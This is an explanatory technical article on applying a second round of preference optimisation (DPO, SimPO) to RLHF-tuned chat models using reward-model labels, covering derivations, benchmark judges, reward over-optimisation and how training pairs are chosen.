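# Further preference optimisation of RLHF-tuned language models with reward-model labels

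## What does it mean to tune a model on preferences a second time?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training raises the probability of responses like the better one. Most developers of chat models do this before release and usually call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers outside those companies have since run preference optimisation on the released models a second time, often using scores from a separate model in place of human judgements. The possible effects of a second round depend on what the first one did, which developers have only partly disclosed.

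### The usual pipeline

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 15.6 trillion tokens. A pretrained model continues text well but does not yet respond to instructions as an assistant would. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer teaches it to do this by training it to reproduce suitable responses to a set of prompts, token by token. These responses can come from another model instead of from people. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that Google DeepMind took most of the responses for Gemma 2, a family of open models, from a larger "teacher" model.

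Comparisons come next, partly because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an expert answer themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the standard recipe in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The developer samples two responses to each prompt from the SFT model and asks annotators which they prefer. The prompt and its chosen and rejected responses form one preference pair. Some developers collect more than the choice itself. For Llama 3.1, Meta's annotators also rated the strength of each preference on four levels, and Meta trained only on pairs from the top two.

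To turn these choices into something a computer can optimise, developers fit a reward model, which gives any response a score meant to predict human preference. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the chosen ("winning") response, *y_l* the rejected ("losing") one, and *r* the score. The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers *y_w*. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for *y_w* gives about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to both leaves the probability unchanged.

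The reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average of −log σ(*r*(*x*,*y_w*) − *r*(*x*,*y_l*)) over the preference pairs, which pushes the scores of chosen responses (*y_w*) above those of rejected ones (*y_l*). The trained model can score responses that no annotator has seen, but its scores become less reliable the more those responses differ from the ones it was trained on.

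The last step trains the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of policy. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first part is the average reward of the responses that the policy π_θ gives to prompts from a dataset *D*, where θ and φ are the adjustable weights of the policy and the reward model. The second part is a penalty, weighted by β, on the KL divergence D_KL, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a fixed copy, the reference model π_ref. In the ordinary pipeline, the reference is the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy within the range of responses where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing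 onto a few high-scoring answers.

For a long time, developers solved this problem with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses during training and limits the size of each update. PPO needs an additional "critic" model to estimate how much reward to expect. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several newer algorithms, including GRPO, that save memory by omitting the critic.

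### Two losses without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective by algebra. The penalised problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

In words, the best policy π* takes each response's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. *Z*(*x*) is the rescaling constant. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But one can turn the equation round and write the reward in terms of the policy:

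$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between them, so it drops out. That leaves a loss containing nothing but the two language models and the data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\{h(y_w)-h(y_l)\}\big)\Big],\qquad h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

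The log ratio *h* measures how much more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference model. Training widens the gap in *h* between the chosen and rejected responses, with most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. The value of β determines how far the policy must move from the reference model to give a particular strength of preference. Meta used 0.1 for Llama 3.1. At that value, the policy must shift the ratio between the two responses' probabilities by a factor of about 22,000 to give a 73% preference for the chosen response. For answers of several hundred tokens, this is a change of a few per cent per token.

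DPO removes the reward model from the training loop but still needs preference labels. The loss does not depend on who chose the preferred response, *y_w*, so the labels can come from a human annotator or from a reward model that scores a batch of responses beforehand. Using a reward model allows further tuning without paying annotators for new labels.

The DPO loss trains the model only to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so the chosen response can become less likely as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls faster. To counter this, Meta added a term to the loss for Llama 3.1 that directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response.

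Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, raised a different objection. When a model generates text, it favours responses with a high average log probability per token, and DPO's implicit reward is something else. After DPO training, they found, the chosen response had the higher average log probability in only about half of the training pairs. Their alternative optimises that average directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

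|*y*| is the number of tokens in a response. Dividing by it removes the handicap that longer responses carry simply because they multiply more probabilities together. The margin γ, a positive number, asks the chosen response to win by a set amount and not merely to win. In SimPO, β only scales the difference. It is not the price of moving away from a reference model, since there is no reference model in the formula, and so the values Meng and colleagues recommend (2.0 to 2.5) do not compare with Meta's 0.1.

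Dropping the reference model saves memory but also removes the explicit constraint on drift. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a small learning rate and varied prompts to limit drift, and they report that the KL divergence stayed low in their runs.

### What counts as a further pass

A further pass is preference optimisation that starts from an instruct model, a released chat model that its developer has already tuned to follow instructions, usually with preference training as well. The loss formulas stay the same. In DPO, the instruct model replaces the SFT model as π_ref, so β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the instruct model. SimPO has no reference model, so the instruct model supplies only the starting weights and, in most experiments, the responses to compare.

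Phrases like "more RLHF" refer to several procedures that differ in the training signal they use. The simplest is to train again on the same kind of signal, as Meta did with Llama 2. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained the early versions using only rejection sampling, in which the model generates many responses to a prompt and is then trained on the one that the reward model scores highest. For later versions, Meta applied PPO to the resulting model. Both steps optimised for the scores of reward models that Meta had trained on its own annotators' choices.

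An outside group normally lacks the developer's annotations and reward model, so it uses a different reward model. Meng and colleagues had each instruct model write five responses per prompt, scored them with a public model called PairRM, and kept the best and worst as a pair. For Gemma 2, they switched to a stronger public reward model, ArmoRM. This second round of tuning both optimises the model further and changes the target it is optimised for. Either change could explain an improvement, and comparing the model only before and after tuning cannot separate their effects.

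Meta made Llama 3.1 with six rounds of tuning on fresh data. In each round, the team collected new human preferences on responses from the latest models and refitted the reward model on all the preference data gathered so far. It then used the reward model to select fine-tuning examples from 10 to 30 samples per prompt, and applied DPO mainly to the newest batches of preference data. The team also made the prompts harder as the models improved. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* seems to describe fine-tuning the pretrained model afresh in every round, in which case each round passed on better data but not its weights. Either way, the later rounds used new human judgements, so their success is evidence for repeated rounds of that kind, and much weaker evidence that a public reward model's labels would have the same effect.

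Counts of preference-tuning passes are therefore imprecise. A "second" pass on Llama 3.1 Instruct would be roughly the seventh. A run that looks like a further pass may also be the model's first preference training, if its developer stopped at SFT.

### What the starting models have already been through

Much of the public evidence on further preference optimisation comes from experiments that start with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it ("it" for instruction-tuned) or Mistral-7B-Instruct. Meng and colleagues, who used all three, note that it is unclear whether the released instruct checkpoints had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or the complete RLHF pipeline. They call the checkpoints "SFT models" for simplicity. In the same passage, they also describe the models as opaque because their "RLHF procedure is not publicly disclosed", which assumes there was one.

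In the post that launched the 8B and 70B Llama 3 models on 18 April, Meta (2024) described their post-training as a combination of SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO, and credited preference training with large gains in reasoning and coding. Llama-3-8B-Instruct therefore counts as RLHF-tuned. The post does not give the number of rounds, the size of the preference dataset or the strength of the KL penalty. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not fill these gaps, because it describes a different recipe, used for Llama 3.1, which was released in July. By then Meta had settled on DPO after finding that it needed less compute than PPO for large models and did better on instruction following.

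Gemma-2-9B-it had also been tuned on preferences before Meng and colleagues trained it further using ArmoRM. The Gemma team applied SFT, then RLHF with a reward model trained on labelled English preference data, and then averaged the weights of several models from runs with different settings. Their reward model was an order of magnitude larger than the policy. ArmoRM has 8 billion parameters, so any improvement from the further pass did not come from using a larger reward model.

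It is less clear whether Mistral-7B-Instruct had already been tuned on preferences, and the answer may depend on the version. Version 0.1 had no reported preference training. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning it on public instruction datasets as a simple demonstration that the base model was easy to tune. Meng and colleagues started from v0.2, which was released in December 2023. Mistral AI's announcement, *La Plateforme* (2023), names direct preference optimisation (DPO) among the alignment techniques behind the company's instruct models in general, but gives no recipe for v0.2. The model card, Mistral AI's *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0-2*, describes the model only as an "instruct fine-tuned version" of its base. Version 0.2 was therefore probably trained with DPO, but this is not established. Gains from tuning it further deserve less weight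 on the present question than gains from the Llama and Gemma models, because some or all of the Mistral gains might be what a first round of preference tuning ordinarily brings.

Many papers report "Base" experiments alongside the "Instruct" ones. In the SimPO paper, the Base experiments start from a pretrained model that the researchers fine-tuned themselves on an open dataset, UltraChat-200k. The model's tuning history is therefore fully known, and the experiments tune it on preferences for the first time. They show which loss works better, but they give little evidence about whether a model already tuned on preferences can improve further.

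### How researchers measure the result

Four measures recur in this work. Three use a language model as judge, and one uses human votes. A later section discusses the biases of language-model judges.

| Measure | Prompts | Opponent | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 fixed instructions | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate; 50% means parity with the opponent |
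| Arena-Hard | 500 fixed prompts | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate; 50% means parity with the opponent |
| MT-Bench | 80 multi-turn questions | None | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Average grade from 1 to 10 |
| Chatbot Arena | Whatever users ask | Another anonymous model | The users | Rating on a scale like chess Elo |

In AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares two answers to each instruction and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average over all instructions is the raw win rate. Because the judge tends to favour longer answers, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) added a correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preferences from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero. The resulting length-controlled win rate estimates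 what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Most papers on further tuning report this figure first.

Arena-Hard is narrower and more technical. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, had GPT-4 Turbo rate them for qualities such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge, and drew 500 from the higher-rated topic clusters. The judge first writes its own solution and then rates its preference on a five-point scale, so a large loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. It compares every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped. A Bradley–Terry fit converts the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate.

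*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced the remaining two. MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories, from writing and roleplay to maths and coding, and the judge grades each answer on its own. Grades from different judges are not comparable. In the SimPO paper, for example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 8.1 when GPT-4 graded it and 6.9 when GPT-4 Turbo did.

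On Chatbot Arena, a user puts a question to two unnamed models, votes for the better response, and only then learns their names. The platform converts the votes into ratings, and the gap between two ratings corresponds to an expected win rate. A gap that looks sizeable on a leaderboard can reflect only a slight preference. In 2024, the Gemma team reported ratings of 1218 for the 27B version of Gemma 2 and 1187 for the 9B version. Under the Elo formula used in chess, that 31-point gap means voters would prefer the larger model about 54% of the time.

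## What could a further round add in principle?

With unlimited data and exact optimisation, a second round of preference optimisation on the same reward model does only what one round with a weaker KL penalty would have done. No real run meets these conditions, but the ideal case is a useful baseline because a gain beyond it must come from something that changed between the rounds.

### Two rounds on the same reward

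The starting point is the exact solution π* behind DPO: the reference distribution times exp(*r*/β), rescaled. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a short proof. For a single prompt and any policy π, one can rewrite the objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second reduces the objective unless π equals π*, so π* is the single best policy. A training run that ends at any other policy π falls short of the optimum by exactly β times the divergence of π from π*.

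Now let π₀ be the model before any preference training, and run two rounds on the same reward with penalties β₁ and β₂. The result of the first round becomes the reference for the second:

$$\pi_1\propto\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta_1},\qquad \pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r/\beta_2}\propto\pi_0\,\exp\!\Big[r\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta_1}+\tfrac{1}{\beta_2}\Big)\Big]$$

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". It hides the rescaling constants, which depend only on the prompt. The last expression has the form of a single round from π₀, with a penalty given by

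$$\frac{1}{\beta_{\text{total}}}=\frac{1}{\beta_1}+\frac{1}{\beta_2}$$

Two rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one round at 0.05, and a round at 0.1 followed by one at 0.01 is equivalent to one at about 0.009. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* that *K* rounds at β are equivalent to one round at β/*K*. They study training on maths and code, where an automatic checker supplies the reward, but the algebra is the same for a reward model.

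If the two rounds use different reward models, the factors still multiply, and the exponent becomes *r*₁/β₁ + *r*₂/β₂. The result is the same as one round on a weighted sum of the two rewards. The first model's errors remain in that sum, so the second reward must outweigh them to correct them.

All this depends on the reference moving. If the second round kept π₀ as its reference and used the same β, π₁ would already be the optimum and training would change nothing. A further DPO pass normally moves the reference, because the released instruct model becomes the new one. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analysed the cases in between, where the reference is a blend of the current policy, with weight α, and a fixed anchor. They worked mainly with IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss. With α = 1, preference advantages add up from round to round,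 and if the preferences rank the responses consistently, the policy converges on always giving the top response. With α below 1, the anchor prevents this, though the policy still becomes more concentrated as α grows. For a fixed reward, the total strength levels off at 1/(1 − α) times that of one round, so an α of 0.9 allows the equivalent of ten rounds.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence in a real model. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then ran repeated cycles of DPO with the newest model's responses as chosen and the initial model's as rejected. When each cycle continued from the previous checkpoint, the trait usually held or grew, in some runs to an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the trait mostly did not grow. The experiment used no reward model,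 so it does not test the formula, but it suggests that a procedure like Llama 3.1's, which seems to restart from the pretrained model in every round, carries less risk of such build-up than repeatedly tuning the same weights.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The first is worthless but harmless, with a true value of 0. The second is good, with a true value of 1. The third is rare and seriously flawed, with a true value of −1. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 4, wrongly ranking the third highest. Every round uses β = 1.

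| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Mean reward-model score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one round | 26.2% | 71.0% | 2.9% | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| After two rounds | 7.0% | 51.4% | 41.6% | 2.18 | 0.10 |
| After three rounds | 0.3% | 5.8% | 93.9% | 3.81 | −0.88 |

The first round looks like a success because it mostly moves probability from the worthless response to the good one, and the flawed response is still only one answer in 35. The second round leaves the model well below where it started, even though the reward model and the penalty are unchanged. This happens because each round multiplies the odds of the flawed response (response 3) against the good one (response 2) by the same factor, *e*³, or about 20. An error too rare to matter in the first round can therefore dominate by the third. Here the odds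 start at 1 to 499 and go to about 1 to 25, then nearly even, then 16 to 1.

The mean reward-model score rises throughout, and it has to. Write *a* for the total strength 1/β_total. As Shu and colleagues note, the mean score grows with *a* at a rate equal to the variance of the scores, which is never negative. The same differentiation, applied to the true value *v*, gives a covariance instead:

$$\frac{d}{da}\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathrm{Var}(r),\qquad \frac{d}{da}\,\mathbb{E}[v]=\mathrm{Cov}(r,v)$$

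So more training on the same reward helps as long as, among the responses the model now gives, the higher-scoring ones are on balance truly better. In the example, this stops being true at a total strength of about 1.05, just after the end of the first round. By about 1.6, the model is worse than before any training. The numbers are invented and show only that such a reversal is possible, but researchers have measured the same rise and fall in experiments with trained models.

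*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that each exact round of iterative DPO brings the policy closer to the optimum implied by the source of the preferences. If that source is the flawed reward model in the example, each such round moves the policy towards response 3.

### Where a real gain could come from

Most simply, a further round could make up for a first round that stopped too early or used too strong a penalty. If the first round in the example had used β = 2, mean true value would have reached only 0.61, and a second round at β = 2 would have raised it to 0.68. A strong initial preference in the reference model can have the same effect as a strong penalty. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that if the reference model favours the worse of two responses strongly enough, the penalised optimum favours it too. A further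 round can then make the model favour the better response.

Researchers can test, without any training, whether a weaker penalty explains the gain from a further round. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that optimal policies at different penalty strengths are all mixtures of the reference model and one aligned model. At each token, the method combines the two models' logits (raw next-token scores), with weight λ on the aligned model and 1 − λ on the reference. Setting λ = 2 approximates halving the penalty strength β, which is what a second identical round would do. On a summarisation task, some values of λ above 1 beat the model trained at β = 0.1, according to a language-model judge, and retraining with weaker penalties confirmed that the original penalty had been too strong. In another task, λ = 2 reduced invented content, while λ = 5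 produced verbatim copying and broken text. If setting λ above 1 helps a model as much as a further round does, a weaker penalty is enough to explain the gain. However, the test needs the first round's reference model, and developers often release only the pretrained and final versions. Using the pretrained model instead would exaggerate the effects of supervised fine-tuning as well.

A more accurate reward model can correct errors that a weaker penalty cannot. Suppose the second round in the example uses one that scores the flawed third response correctly, at −1. That response's probability falls from 2.9% to 0.5%. Mean true value rises from 0.68 to 0.87, whereas it would have dropped to 0.10 with the old reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which a "gold" reward model stands in for true preference and other reward models learn from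 varying numbers of comparisons. Under the same exponential reweighting, the gold score rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in comparisons helped a little less than the last. An experiment could isolate this source of gain by changing only the reward model, keeping the prompts, responses and loss fixed, and asking people which resulting model they prefer.

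New samples can also help, though how much depends on who labels them. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual argument. A reward model learns mostly from an early policy's responses, few of which are very good. As the policy improves, its responses become unlike those, and the reward model's scores for them become unreliable. Collecting human preferences on the new responses and refitting the reward model corrects this.

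In this example, what a further round adds depends on the labeller. If a researcher samples five responses per prompt, as Meng and colleagues did, the flawed response turns up for about 5 prompts in 1,000 before training and about 135 in 1,000 after the first round. A careful annotator then has about 135 chances to reject it, whereas a frozen reward model will mark it as chosen every time.

Fresh samples can still help when a frozen reward model labels them, because a fixed dataset gives no direct evidence about responses that are missing from it. Shu and colleagues prove that, for the same total number of samples, drawing some from the improved policy makes a rare high-scoring response more likely to appear at all, provided its starting probability is not zero. This brings the policy closer to the reward model's optimum. Dong and colleagues, who also used a reward model because human labels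 cost too much, conjecture that this works because reward models usually generalise better than policies do. Comparing old and fresh samples under one labeller would measure the benefit of covering new responses, while comparing human labels with the frozen model's scores on the same fresh samples would measure the benefit of correcting those scores.

New prompts are another source of gain. The formulas apply to each prompt separately, and a first round with few coding questions may have left the model's coding answers almost unchanged. A further round with more coding questions would in effect be the first round for them. The gain should then be concentrated in the categories that the new prompts added, which a breakdown of results by category would show.

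Finally, the training target may have moved towards a particular judge's preferences. If a new reward model and a benchmark's judge both favour long answers with many headings, the second round will raise the benchmark score whether or not users like the result. The gain should then shrink after a correction for length or under a different judge, and it should be small in blind human votes. Scores on questions with checkable answers might fall. These checks matter because most published gains from further tuning were measured by automatic judges.

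### Limits of the idealisation

Real DPO training may not approach π*, partly because of the form of the labels. A reward model always marks the higher-scoring response as chosen, whether it leads by 0.1 points or by 4, and under the Bradley–Terry model a response that always wins has an infinitely higher reward. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analysed the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the model is flexible enough to fit them all. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the gap between chosen and rejected responses grows without limit. A larger β can slow this growth but not stop it. Some of the policies that minimise the loss put nearly all their probability on responses outside the training data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) similarly shows that when the data do not cover all the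 responses, a policy can minimise the IPO loss while its KL divergence from the reference is unbounded.

In practice, researchers avoid these end points by stopping early, often after a single pass through the data at a low learning rate. The number of steps and the learning rate then determine the strength of a round as much as β does, so adding up values of 1/β gives only a rough estimate of how far two rounds have moved the policy. The sum is meaningless for SimPO, whose loss contains no reference model. Fisch and colleagues propose training the policy to match the size of the reward differences instead of the preference labels alone, which restores the KL-penalised target if the data are varied enough.

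Even a perfect labeller would not guarantee that a further DPO round helps, because the derivation assumes that the policy can adjust the probability of every response independently, while a real network shares its weights across all of them. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) constructed a small case with three responses worth 1, 2 and 0 and a model with a single adjustable weight, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If most of the training pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO raises the probability of the first and so lowers that of the second, which is the best. Average true reward ends up below its starting value, even with unlimited data labelled according to the true rewards. Exactly maximising the penalised objective within the same model could not lower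 it below that value. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that DPO and two-stage RLHF share an optimum under ideal conditions but can reach different results when the policy class does not contain the optimal policy or the reward model cannot represent the true rewards.

Errors in the labels can also pass from one round to the next through the reference model. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of DPO on a supervised Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. After each round, a reward model labelled the new responses, and the researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random. Quality peaked in the second round and fell in the third. Because the flips were random, such a decline does not require a systematic flaw in the reward model like the one in the example. The experiment does not show how much of the fall came from the noise and how much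 from optimising the same reward for too long.

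## How does a reward model label the training data?

A reward model can label the whole training set before the policy's weights change. The researcher picks a set of prompts, samples several responses to each from the instruct model, scores them with the reward model, and keeps two per prompt, one as chosen and one as rejected. DPO or SimPO then trains the policy on these pairs. Published recipes differ in the source of the responses, the number sampled per prompt, the kind of model that scores them, and the rule for selecting the pair.

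### Two documented recipes

The SimPO recipe takes its prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of instructions with responses from several models. Meng and colleagues replaced those responses by having each instruct model write five new responses to each prompt. They used a temperature of 0.8, which makes sampling slightly less random than using the model's unaltered probabilities. They labelled the data once and did not refresh it during training.

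Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used the same procedure to compare reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, as part of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, each on labels from a different reward model. All nine reward models scored the same 128,000 responses. For each prompt, they drew the rank of the rejected response at random and used that rank for every reward model. Apart from chance, differences between the nine trained models therefore come from the labels.

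| | SimPO | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | UltraFeedback | 7,000 from Chatbot Arena, 500 exam questions (MMLU-Pro), 500 competition maths problems (MATH) |
| Samples per prompt | 5 | 16 |
| Temperature | 0.8 | Random for each response, up to 1.3 |
| Labeller | PairRM, later ArmoRM | Nine reward models, one per training run |
| Chosen response | Highest score | Highest score |
| Rejected response | Lowest score | Random rank |

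PPE's pairs have a higher-scoring chosen response on average than pairs made from the best and worst of 5, but a narrower gap between the two responses, if the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that they roughly do. On such a curve, the best of 5 responses lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the worst lies equally far below it, a gap of 2.33. The best of 16 lies 1.77 above the mean and a random one of the others about 0.12 below, a gap of 1.88.

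Neither recipe needs new human labels, which saves a lot of human work. When Frick and colleagues put their trained models on Chatbot Arena, they collected 12,190 human votes in six days. Finding the best of 16 responses by comparing pairs takes at least 15 comparisons per prompt, or 120,000 for 8,000 prompts. At that pace, collecting them would take about two months, though paid annotators might work faster than volunteers. A scoring model needs one pass over each response, which takes much less time than generating it, because a model writes token by token but can process a finished response all at once.

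### Kinds of labeller

PairRM is a pairwise ranker that reads a prompt with two responses and predicts which response is better. A full ranking takes 10 comparisons for 5 responses and 120 for 16. Athene-RM and Skywork-Reward are Bradley–Terry scorers, which the first section describes. They score one response at a time, so 16 responses take 16 passes.

ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model) also scores responses one at a time. It first rates several qualities separately, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, then combines the ratings using weights that depend on the prompt. The choice of labeller can matter a good deal. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct by DPO on PairRM's labels, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 40.3% on AlpacaEval 2. In their later runs with ArmoRM, it reached 48.2%, according to Xiao and colleagues.

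A general-purpose language model can do the same job if prompted to grade responses. The Japanese developers of LLM-jp-4 had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, score four responses per prompt, with separate instructions for helpfulness and safety (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). Changing the criterion takes only a new prompt, whereas a reward model would need retraining. However, the grades often tie. When they did, the team picked one of the top-scoring responses at random as chosen and up to two of the lowest-scoring as rejected. The team used these labels for a first round of preference training, on models trained with supervised fine-tuning.

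A policy trained with DPO can label its own responses, because β times the log ratio of the probabilities that the policy and its reference model assign to a response acts as a reward. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 responses per prompt from a DPO-tuned model, ranked them by this implicit reward with a penalty for length, and trained the model to prefer the best response to the worst. They also mixed in some of the original preference data. After two rounds, length-controlled win rates had risen by more than 8 points for both models they tested.

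In the ideal case of the previous section, such labels contain no new information. If the first round took the model from π₀ to π₁, the implicit reward is β log(π₁/π₀), so an exact second round at the same β only repeats the first. The gain must then come from a weaker effective penalty, the fresh responses, the length penalty or the replayed human data. Like the decoding-time test in the previous section, the method needs the first round's reference model.

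### How strongly does picking the best of n select?

Picking the best of *n* responses already moves the data away from the instruct model, before any training. To measure how far, let *u* be the fraction of the model's responses that score below a given response. For a random response, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n*, its density is *n u*^(*n*−1), because all the others must score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

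$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n\,u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The average of *u* is *n*/(*n*+1), which is how often the best of *n* beats an ordinary response according to the same labeller.

| Samples *n* | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate over an ordinary response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 83% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 97% |
| 400 | 4.99 | 99.8% |

A nat is the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms. Each doubling of *n* adds just under 0.7 nats, so the compute needed for sampling grows much faster than the strength of selection.

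Earlier papers treated the divergence formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound, as is the win-rate formula. The divergence formula is accurate when the *n* responses are unlikely to include duplicates, which is normal for long answers. When a prompt has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large *n* is.

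These values describe the chosen responses. The trained policy can move much further, as a result from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, makes clear. If the chosen responses come from a distribution π_w and the rejected ones independently from π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

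Suppose the chosen responses are the best of *n* samples and the rejected ones are ordinary samples from the reference model. At β = 1, the optimum reproduces the distribution of the chosen responses. At smaller β, it matches the distribution of the best of 1 + (*n*−1)/β samples. With *n* = 5 and β = 0.1, that is the best of 41, which has a KL divergence of about 2.7 nats from the reference model. With β = 0.01, the value Xiao and colleagues used for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it is the best of 401, at about 5 nats. The penalty strength β can therefore matter more than the number of samples.

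Real pairs violate the assumption of independence because both responses come from the same batch and the chosen one always has the higher score. The labels therefore don't limit how far apart training should push the two responses, as in the case that Fisch and colleagues analysed.

### Which two responses to keep

Drawing more samples per prompt gives a better chosen response but not always a better model. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct by DPO on the best and worst of *n* samples, as scored by ArmoRM. The model's length-controlled win rate rose from about 24% to 45.2% with 5 samples and 46.9% with 20, but only to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400, even though the training loss reached lower values as *n* grew.

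The trouble lay in the rejected response. Xiao and colleagues kept the best of 400 as chosen and varied only its partner:

| Rejected response | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest score of 400 | 42.0% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| 1 standard deviation below the mean | 48.3% |
| Mean score | 48.2% |
| 1 standard deviation above the mean | 42.3% |
| 2 standard deviations above the mean | 28.4% |

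Xiao and colleagues single out the response two standard deviations below the mean as crucial, but responses from there up to the mean did almost equally well, and differences of under a point on 805 prompts are too small to rank them. The results more clearly support avoiding both extremes. Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor result for the very worst response to overfitting on outliers. They also argue that the learning signal fades as the gap between the two responses' scores widens, but the DPO loss does not contain those scores. A simpler explanation may be that the worst of 400 responses is often broken in some obvious way, and a model that almost never writes such a response learns little from being trained to avoid it.

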